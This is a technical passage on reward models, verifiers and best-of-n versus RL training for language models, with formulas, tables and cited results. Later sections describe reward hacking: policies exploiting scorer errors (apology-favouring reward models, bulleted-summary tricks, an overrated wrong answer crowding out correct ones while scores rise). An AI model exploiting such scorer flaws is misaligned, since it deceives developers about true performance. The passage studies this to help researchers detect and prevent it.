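Ranks also create differences between equally good solutions. Suppose that seven of eight solutions are correct and score about 0.95, while the wrong one scores 0.1. GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The rank scheme spreads the correct solutions from 2 down to −1.43, so training makes three of them less likely because of score differences that may be pure noise. RewardBench 2 tests whether scorers have such spurious preferences, using questions with several equally correct answers. Ranks also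 discard the size of the gap between good and bad solutions. If one solution is correct and seven are wrong, the correct one gets 2 instead of 2.65, and three wrong ones get positive advantages because ranks don't record how much worse they are.

Ranks can't correct a wrong order either. *GRRM* (2026), which develops a scorer for machine translation, points out that GRPO already depends on the order within each group, so placing a worse translation above a better one gives the policy a wrong training signal. The paper proposes a better ranker as the remedy.

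### Training a policy to imitate its own best-of-n

The earlier formula for the probability that best-of-n returns an output becomes simpler if no single output has a noticeable probability. All n samples have quantiles of at most u with probability uⁿ. As *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows, differentiating this gives the density of the winner's quantile:

n · uⁿ⁻¹.

A single sample from the original policy is equally likely to fall at any score quantile, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the top 17 percent of outputs become more likely. The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1), or 94 percent, which is also its chance of beating a fresh sample from the original policy.

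The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners. The average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the original model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The divergence is lower when some outputs are common enough to appear more than once among the samples. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

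Training can also aim for the best-of-n distribution. Since uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) · log u), that distribution is the optimum for the log-quantile reward from *BOND* when the penalty weight is 1/(n − 1). Using u itself as the reward gives almost the same result. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the optimal policy for that reward also beats the original policy 94.1 percent of the time. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates the optimum for the raw scores too. A policy trained to the optimum using only the scorer's ranking could therefore do as well with one sample as reranking does with sixteen.

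The average quantile is a win rate, so this kind of training doesn't strictly need scores. *Faster WIND* (2024) notes that developers can maximise a win rate using only a model that predicts which output people would prefer.

The scorer's mistakes carry over, however. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) links the win rate lost under the true reward to the scorer's pairwise errors. In a simple version of the argument, if the scorer misorders a share ε of pairs of the original policy's outputs, and the new policy makes no output more than M times as likely as before, the true win rate can fall short of the apparent one by at most M · ε. For best-of-16, M is 16, so misordering 1 percent of pairs could put the true win rate up to 16 percentage points below the apparent one. At 10 percent, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.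 The bound applies equally to reranking and to a policy that has learned to imitate reranking.

*BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation) tried to learn the best-of-n distribution in two ways, by fine-tuning the policy on the winners of best-of-n and by using a policy gradient with the log-quantile as the reward. On a news summarisation task with n = 8, fine-tuning on winners alone raised the quantiles of the policy's outputs less than the policy gradient did. An equal mixture of the two raised them about as much as the policy gradient and matched the best-of-n distribution more closely overall. BoNBoN, a related method from 2024, combines fine-tuning on the best outputs with preference training on pairs of best and worst outputs.

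*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of imitation can make a policy at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the policy it started from. A larger n would raise that limit, but it also magnifies errors in the estimated quantiles. If the estimate for an output at quantile 0.90 is 0.95, its weight at n = 16 is 2.25 times too high. BOND addresses this by repeating a step with a small n. Applying best-of-2 to a policy that has already learned best-of-2 gives best-of-4 of the original policy, and ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024.

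The practical version of BOND uses only the order in which the scorer ranks outputs. For each prompt, it samples one output from the policy and two from a slowly updated copy. The policy's output gets a penalty of log 16 only if it scores below both of the others. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this gave a higher reward for a given KL divergence than a standard policy gradient did at any of four penalty weights. Google used the method to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

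Later work found a further use for the even spread of quantiles. With a quantile reward and a penalty weight λ, the constant Z in the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which is normally impossible to compute, is just the average of exp(u/λ) over a uniform u:

Z = λ · (exp(1/λ) − 1).

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this to compute how much more or less likely each output should become. With λ = 0.1, an output at the top should become 10 times more likely and one at the median 15 times less likely. Training is then ordinary regression towards these targets, and it can use stored outputs instead of fresh samples.

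On programming problems from LeetCode, the method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9 to 32.7 percent. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, reached 30.2 percent, and REBEL, which fits the raw gaps between two outputs' scores, reached 26.1. These methods differ in more than their use of ranks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the gaps. On chat, a Llama model trained with the method on one dataset had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6 percent, compared with 47.7 for DPO, while a Mistral model trained on another dataset tied with DPO at 38.8.

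The same experiments suggest that a quantile retains information that a single comparison loses. The reward model's builders had corrected its scores to keep longer answers from getting undue credit. Policies trained on the model's pairwise verdicts still favored longer answers, but those trained on quantiles or raw gaps showed little such preference. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that reducing each pair to a winner and a loser discarded the correction.

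### Steeper and flatter rewards

Developers can also bend the scores with an increasing curve. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from Bradley-Terry scores and replaces each score r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the log-probability that annotators would prefer the output to the reference. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts. Raising an output from 2 points below the reference to level with it adds 1.43 to the reward, while a further 2 points add 0.57 and the next 2 only 0.11. Training then concentrates on repairing poor outputs instead of pushing good ones to extreme scores. BOND's log-quantile has a similar shape, with a random output from the policy in place of the fixed reference.

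A steeper curve is better if the developers will also use best-of-n on the trained policy. They then need the policy's best outputs to be excellent but can tolerate poor ones, which best-of-n will discard. *InfAlign* derives the ideal curve and finds that exp(10u) comes close to it for best-of-4. Under this reward, the gap between the 90th percentile and the top is about 94 times the gap between the median and the bottom. In tests with Google's PaLM-2, the resulting policies had best-of-4 win rates up to 3 percent higher on helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher on summaries than the best competing method. A larger reward model, not people, judged the outputs.

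The right curve also depends on how many outputs are correct. Suppose a scorer ranks every correct output above every wrong one, with no ties. The table gives the correlation between correctness and each of three rewards that use this order. As shown earlier, the gain at a small KL divergence is proportional to this correlation.

| Reward | 5% of outputs correct | 50% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
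| log u | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| u | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| exp(10u) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

On a hard prompt, the steep curve gives twice the gain of plain ranks, and on an easy one the logarithm does best. An exact checker would have a correlation of 1 in every column. The scorer orders the outputs perfectly, but you can't tell from the order alone where the correct outputs end, and no single curve can put that boundary in the right place for all prompts.

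*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using the scorer only to rank outputs. During training, the scorer selects the best of n samples, and a separate measure of the true reward evaluates the selected output. If the scorer overrates some kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to avoid producing it.

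This objective also gives more weight to hard prompts. If the scorer selects perfectly, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a small increase in p raises that probability in proportion to n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 16, this factor is 7.4 on a prompt with a 5 percent success rate and 0.0005 on one with a 50 percent rate. Ordinary training would give the same increase in p equal weight on both prompts. On the MATH benchmark, the methods raised the best-of-32 accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26.8 to 30.8 percent. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples rose further, from 60.0 to 67.0 percent, so the scorer failed to pick out many of the additional correct answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) continues this work with an objective based on the best of k samples.

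### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

A threshold turns a ranking into accept-or-reject decisions. Developers can then fine-tune the policy on accepted outputs, or use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ideal results of these two methods converge as the weight λ of the KL penalty approaches zero. The optimal policy under that penalty has the exponential form given earlier, with η = 1/λ, so it multiplies the probability of each accepted output by exp(1/λ)/Z and that of each rejected output by 1/Z. As λ approaches zero, the probability of rejected outputs goes to zero and the accepted ones keep their original proportions, which gives the same distribution as rejection sampling.

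When the policy is right 30 percent of the time, rejection sampling with the earlier verifier, which accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 10 percent of wrong ones, can reach at most 79 percent accuracy. The accuracy of the optimal trained policy approaches the same figure. The verifier accepts 34 percent of all outputs, so the policy has to move only log(1/0.34) = 1.08 nats to get there. In this limit, rejection sampling does the extra computation at inference, drawing an average of 2.9 samples per answer, while training does it beforehand so that the policy needs only one. Both uses require a high proportion of the outputs the verifier accepts to be correct.

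The proposition assumes discrete outputs, a fixed threshold and training that finds the exact optimum. The KL penalty must also shrink towards zero without reaching it. With no penalty, any policy that produces only accepted outputs earns the maximum reward, even one that always gives the same wrong answer, if the verifier accepts it. Even a tiny penalty rules this out, because it favours keeping the accepted outputs in their original proportions. The result therefore doesn't cover training recipes that omit the penalty, such as DAPO.

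Evidence on the practical version is mixed. Dorner and colleagues offer their proposition as an explanation for why Xiong and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on accepted outputs was competitive with reinforcement learning. But in LeetCode experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, fine-tuning only on correct solutions lowered the average share of tests passed from 20.9 to 18.8 percent, while the methods that also learned from worse solutions improved on the starting model. The proposition describes the best possible policy for each prompt, and a neural network fine-tuned on a limited set of accepted solutions may not come close to that policy on new problems.

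## How do wrong verdicts affect training?

Many verifiers only accept or reject outputs, and most of them make mistakes. As shown earlier, false accepts limit how accurate reranking can be. In training, no single verdict matters much because the policy learns from many thousands of them, so the mistakes can partly cancel out if they are random.

### Random errors shrink the signal

As before, t and f are the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Let v be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that errors are independent of the output given its correctness: among correct outputs, each is equally likely to be rejected, and among wrong outputs, each is equally likely to be accepted. The expected verdict is then

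E[v | c] = f + (t − f) · c.

If the policy's accuracy on a prompt is p, the average verdict is f + (t − f) · p. Subtracting this baseline gives an expected advantage of

(t − f) · (c − p).

A perfect verifier would give c − p. Random errors therefore multiply the expected signal by t − f without changing its direction, as long as t is greater than f. If t equals f, the expected signal is zero, and if t is smaller than f, training makes wrong answers more common.

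*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for GRPO and concludes that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. In the paper's model, accuracy approaches 100 percent on every prompt that the policy sometimes solves, provided that t exceeds f and there is no KL penalty.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result of Dorner and colleagues, in which a policy trained on a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 ends at 79 percent accuracy, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Dorner and colleagues give each output a fixed verdict and let the policy learn exactly which wrong outputs pass. In the model of Rad and colleagues, wrong outputs that pass have nothing in common, so the policy can't learn to favour them.

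With a KL penalty, random verifier errors lower the policy's accuracy even in the long run. If the penalty has weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp((t − f)/λ), where t and f are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers. If the policy starts at 30 percent accuracy and λ is 0.5, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 76 percent, while one with t − f = 0.5 raises it to 54 percent. Halving λ would let the weaker verifier reach 76 percent too.

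### Three verifiers compared

Suppose the policy is right 30 percent of the time. The table compares three verifiers, using the earlier formula for the reranking ceiling. The correlation between verdict and correctness is

Corr(v, c) = (t − f) · √( p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)) ),

where a = tp + f(1 − p) is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts.

| Verifier | t | f | Reranking ceiling | First-step signal (t − f) | Correlation |
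|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| High-precision | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| High-recall | 1 | 0.3 | 59% | 0.7 | 0.64 |

The high-precision verifier is the best reranker when there are many samples. If the system submits a random candidate that this verifier accepts, it succeeds 48 percent of the time with four samples and 93 percent with sixteen. With the balanced verifier, it succeeds 64 percent of the time with four samples and 79 percent with sixteen. The high-precision verifier overtakes the balanced one at ten samples.

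The verifier that rejects half of the correct answers is not the best one to train on at the start, because its signal is the weakest of the three. Reranking needs only one accepted correct answer, so these rejections do little harm if there are many samples. In training, though, every rejected correct output gets the same downward push as a wrong one.

If each output's verdict is fixed, the correlation determines the gain at a small KL divergence, as shown earlier. Under GRPO, it also determines the initial training speed relative to a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues show that after division by the exact standard deviation, the expected advantages of correct and wrong outputs differ by (t − f)/√(a(1 − a)), compared with 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a perfect verifier. The ratio of these differences is the correlation, so the balanced verifier starts training at 77 percent of the speed of a perfect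 one.

As the policy improves, the best teacher changes. The table gives the correlations at three levels of accuracy.

| Policy accuracy | Balanced | High-precision | High-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

False accepts are the main source of noise when most outputs are wrong, and false rejects are the main source when most are correct. By this measure, the high-precision verifier does best below 14 percent accuracy, the balanced one between 14 and 67 percent, and the high-recall one above that. The order of the reranking ceilings is the same at every accuracy, because it depends only on the ratio of t to f. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected signal stays at t − f times that of a perfect verifier, and the balanced verifier gives the strongest signal at every accuracy.

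Small groups weaken this pattern. At 5 percent accuracy, the high-precision verifier rejects every output in two-thirds of groups of sixteen. Those groups contribute nothing to training, which is enough to make the balanced verifier the better one for training again. In groups of four, the estimated standard deviation corrects so little that the speed of learning depends almost entirely on t − f.

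Sometimes one verifier is better than another for both reranking and training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. For a policy with 30 percent accuracy, the rule-based checker has both a higher reranking ceiling (100 versus 52 percent) and a stronger training signal (0.90 versus 0.50).

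### Training on deliberately wrong verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped some of the results at random. The model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training and 20.8 percent after training on unaltered results. It solved 18.6 percent after training with t − f = 0.7, and 13.4 percent, almost no improvement, with t = f. With t − f = −0.1, it solved only 0.16 percent. As the researchers had predicted, training helped when t was greater than f and hurt when t was less than f. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

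Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found similar tolerance. Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40 percent of questions, which leaves an average t − f of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting t − f of 0.4.

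El Mansouri and colleagues found that randomly flipping verdicts lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed length and with a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy. They also omitted PPO-style clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. How well training tolerates random errors therefore depends heavily on the model and the training recipe.

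If developers know t and f, they can replace each verdict v with (v − f)/(t − f), which has an expected value of c. For a single prompt, this only rescales the updates. It can help more when error rates differ between prompts, because it restores the balance between the prompts. The correction can't help reranking, since it leaves accepted outputs above rejected ones. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

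### False accepts against false rejects

Two studies varied the two kinds of error separately. One is the experiment by Rad and colleagues. In the other, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimals. The table gives final accuracy in percent. Within each row, t − f is the same for both kinds of error.

| Model and task | t − f | False accepts only | False rejects only | No errors |
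|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 0.8 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 0.5 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 0.8 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 0.5 | 87.4 | 80.0 | 93.5 |

False accepts harmed both Qwen models more than false rejects did. For OLMo, false rejects did more harm, by 7.4 points at the higher error rate. A third experiment, in *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), found almost no difference. Training with a noise correction gave 71.8 percent accuracy when most errors were false accepts and 72.0 percent when most were false rejects.

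The Python result fits the formula for GRPO. At 12.8 percent accuracy, and with an exact standard deviation, the formula predicts that a policy learns 2.3 times as fast from a verifier that makes only false rejects as from one that makes only false accepts. Estimating the standard deviation from groups of eight, as in this experiment, reduces the ratio to about 1.25. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis favours the verifier that makes only false accepts. It predicts that the policy's error rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if there are no false rejects, but only in inverse proportion to training time if there are some.

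The formula doesn't explain the arithmetic results, because Egashira and colleagues used groups of four, in which the two kinds of error should slow learning almost equally. Accuracy varied modestly between their random seeds, so the Qwen differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The OLMo gap is harder to attribute to chance. OLMo may still have been catching up when training ended after 500 steps, since the theory puts no limit on how long a delay can last. The experiments don't support a general rule that one kind of error is worse for training, although false accepts are clearly worse for reranking with many samples.

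### Is precision what matters?

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is, based on a verifier whose recall t (the share of correct answers it accepts) varied widely. Their training method needs no answer key. The policy answers each maths problem eight times, and a software pipeline translates the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a proof checker. If the pipeline finds a proof, the outputs with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

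The pipeline confirmed about 30 percent of correct answers with one proof attempt and nearly 90 percent with sixteen. Precision stayed near 85 percent throughout, falling short of 100 percent mainly because the translation into Lean sometimes changed the problem. The policy's final accuracy was similar in every case, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the high precision.

The experiment can't establish this, because precision barely varied. The derivation offers another explanation. If half of the proposed answers are correct, raising recall from 30 to 90 percent at constant precision raises t − f from about 0.25 to 0.74. Both values are positive, so the theory predicts that higher recall speeds up learning without changing the final result.

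When no proof is found, the method also gives the policy a fallback reward to learn from. This reward slightly penalises the most common answer and favours the better-supported answers among the rest. Across three models, replacing the fallback with a reward of zero lowered the average benchmark score by 1.3 points, so the fallback may have made up for some of the missing proofs when recall was low.

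Chen and colleagues also compared their Lean verifier with an LLM judge. The judge had higher recall (96 versus 88 percent) but lower precision (76 versus 85 percent), and policies trained with it scored 1.0 to 2.3 points lower on average. This fits their explanation, but it may also reflect t − f, which would be higher for the Lean verifier (0.72 versus 0.66) if half the answers were correct. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier with a precision of only 25 to 39 percent improved training when its verdicts adjusted the weight of each vote for an answer, though using the same verdicts as a strict filter did harm.

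Some naturally occurring false accepts also seem to matter less in training than in reranking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examine training on the original unit tests of MBPP, which Stroebl and colleagues had found to limit the gains from repeated sampling. They report that these tests accepted 15 percent of the starting model's programs that a longer test suite rejected, although only about half of those programs were actually wrong. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The share of false accepts did not grow over 800 training steps.

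### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores the output has t = f. Reranking with it is no better than picking an output at random, and its expected training signal is zero. Yet in a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct verdicts. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

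Researchers disagree about the cause of these gains, but none of their explanations depends on the reward carrying information about correctness. One explanation is that clipping in GRPO reinforces habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help this model with maths. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A third explanation, from researchers who found gains in other models too, is the strength of the starting model.

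A gain after training is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is good. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) make this point about code verifiers, because the result of a training run depends on the model's prior ability and the optimisation process as well as the reward. A run with random rewards helps to separate the reward's effect from the other two. In the experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor described earlier, random rewards added 0.6 points, so most of the 4.6-point gain from their judge must have come from its scores.

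Venkatkrishna and colleagues prefer to test scorers directly, on lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which is fully correct. They use the scorer's choice of the best program to predict how useful it will be for best-of-n, and its ordering of the whole list to predict how useful it will be for training. Neither measure depends on how far apart the scores are.

Random rewards can also do harm. When Chen and colleagues gave random rewards to unproved answers, the average score was 4.1 points lower than when they gave those answers zero. Random rewards cancel out only on average, so they still change the policy in any finite run.

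### Graded scores against binary verdicts

A verifier often gets its verdict by applying a threshold to a graded score. The threshold that suits reranking may not suit training. In an earlier example, three equally common groups of outputs were correct 90, 80 and 10 percent of the time, and calibrated scores had a correlation of 0.73 with correctness. Accepting the top two groups gives 85 percent precision and a correlation of 0.72, so training loses almost nothing. Accepting only the top group raises precision, and therefore the reranking ceiling, to 90 percent, but lowers the correlation to 0.43.

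Verdicts lose more when the true reward is itself graded. Liu and colleagues, in their work on image verifiers, calculate how many pairs of outputs a binary verdict can put in order. If q_k is the probability that an image meets exactly k of a prompt's K requirements, an error-free verdict that accepts only perfect images correctly orders a share of

2q_K(1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²)

of the pairs that differ in quality. Suppose 10 percent of images meet all five requirements, and 30 percent each meet four, three and two. The verdict then orders only 25 percent of those pairs and ties the rest, while an error-free count of the requirements met orders them all. If the aim of reranking is a perfect image, both scorers do equally well whenever the samples include one. The ties matter in training, where Liu and colleagues report that their graded verifier clearly outperformed binary ones as a reward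 for text-to-image generation.

However, a graded score can also reward partial success that the user doesn't value, such as when a program passes four of five tests but fails the one that matters.

### Real errors cluster

The derivation assumed that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass and all correct outputs are equally likely to fail, which is rarely true of real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of a maths checker in which whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of one configuration's failures on answers it was meant to handle. Some LLM judges approve a response that consists only of a colon. Wrong reference answers can also match the policy's typical mistakes. In one study, such labels lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10 percent of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. A noise correction failed in that study even when it used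 the true error rates.

When a verifier's errors cluster, they can reverse the signal for some outputs while leaving t and f unchanged. Suppose the balanced verifier's false accepts all come from one recognisable kind of wrong answer, which always passes and makes up 10 percent of wrong answers. The overall false-accept rate is still 0.1, and with a policy accuracy of 30 percent the average verdict is still 0.34. But this kind of wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, while correct answers average 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56. The policy can learn to exploit such an error. Egashira and colleagues found that with errors like this, the damage depended on which outputs the verifier wrongly accepted, not on its overall error rate.

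## Why does long training expose errors that reranking hides?

Best-of-n makes a rare, overrated output at most n times as likely, but training can turn it into the policy's usual answer. Later batches then contain many variations on it.

### One answer in a thousand

In an earlier example, a policy answers correctly 30 percent of the time and gives a peculiar wrong answer once in 1,000 samples. The scorer gives correct answers 0.99, the peculiar wrong answer 1, and all other answers 0. The table compares best-of-16 with the optimal policy for the KL-penalised training objective at three penalty weights λ.

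| | Correct | Peculiar wrong answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 30% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 98% | 1.6% | 1.19 |
| Training, λ = 0.01 | 99% | 0.9% | 1.20 |
| Training, λ = 0.002 | 67% | 33% | 2.46 |
| Training, λ = 0.001 | 1% | 99% | 6.76 |

At about 1.2 nats, training is no more vulnerable to the error than best-of-16, but further training causes damage. Between the third row and the last, accuracy falls from 99 percent to 1 percent while the average score rises from 0.990 to almost 1, so a developer who watched only the score would see a small improvement. Best-of-n would need about 4,300 samples per prompt to return the peculiar answer as often as the last policy does.

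Training also has more chances to find rare errors. If the scorer overrates one output in 100,000, best-of-16 returns such an output at most once in about 6,000 prompts. A training run of 500 steps with 2,000 outputs per step samples a million outputs, about ten of which contain the error, and it reinforces each of them. Because one network answers every prompt, a trick that works on one prompt can spread to others. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

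In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse the problem as a change in the distribution of outputs. Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of outputs from the starting policy. If the model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for those outputs is generally not the best fit for the outputs of a later policy. No amount of preference data from the starting policy can remove this mismatch.

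### True reward against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in both reranking and training with the same scorers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward in place of human annotators, whose labels would have been too expensive. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used them for best-of-n and for PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

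Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in true reward. The curves that fitted the results were

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d),

with α and β fitted separately for each use. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Elementary calculus puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at 7.4 times.

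Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, because the formula's slope is infinite there.

The curves show averages, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model chose "A sponge" from 10 samples. From 100 samples it chose a description of a tornado, which had a much lower true reward. From 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes, which the large reward model rated slightly above the sponge.

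In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimise. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In training, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth may be unrelated to the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

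Reranking and training looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against the score. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the score and true reward, but it later reached a higher peak in true reward than best-of-n did. Training can therefore achieve more than reranking with the same scorer, provided that it stops in time.

Larger scorers withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the scorer grew, while β fell. The formulas imply that a fall in β matters more in training than in reranking. If α is fixed and α/β rises from 2 to 3, the KL divergence at the peak becomes 7.4 times larger for reinforcement learning but only 2.25 times larger for best-of-n. Policy size made little difference, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

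Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline alone. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average then have a true reward 1 point above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer might learn to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data, and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

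*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data behind its scorer. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and K the KL divergence, then

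gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise this limit. Here, 2pM is the largest possible average number of compared responses that are relevant to a prompt. About five relevant responses per prompt are enough for log(1 + 2pM) to reach the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, but reaching 10 nats would require about 22,000. A scorer trained on modest data may therefore be adequate for reranking even when it is no longer useful for training.

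Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects true reward by training reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), although for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The same pattern held for best-of-n and for an idealised form of training that reweighted 8,192 stored responses per prompt exponentially by score. But reweighting can't create new responses, as actual training can, so the experiment leaves out one of the main differences between training and reranking.

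### Errors among the best outputs

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues ask which of a scorer's errors do the most harm. Their theorem assumes that the true rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The score is a function of the true reward and has the same uniform distribution, so a bad scorer can shuffle the outputs but can't change the overall spread of scores. Let g(u) be the true reward of an output with score u. The optimal policy for penalty weight λ then has a win rate against the starting policy of

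∫₀¹ g(u) · exp(u/λ) du / (λ · (exp(1/λ) − 1)).

The trained policy's KL divergence depends only on λ, not on how the scorer ranks the outputs. Best-of-n has a similar formula, which weights each score by n · uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the score's quantile. Both weights rise steeply towards the top, so errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most.

The next table applies these formulas to three scorers. The first orders all outputs correctly, the second reverses the order of the best tenth, and the third orders the best tenth correctly but reverses the order of the rest.

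| | KL divergence (nats) | Weight on top tenth | Win rate, all correct | Win rate, top tenth reversed | Win rate, only top tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, λ = 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 81% | 94% | 92% | 79% |
| Training, λ = 0.02 | 2.91 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 98% |

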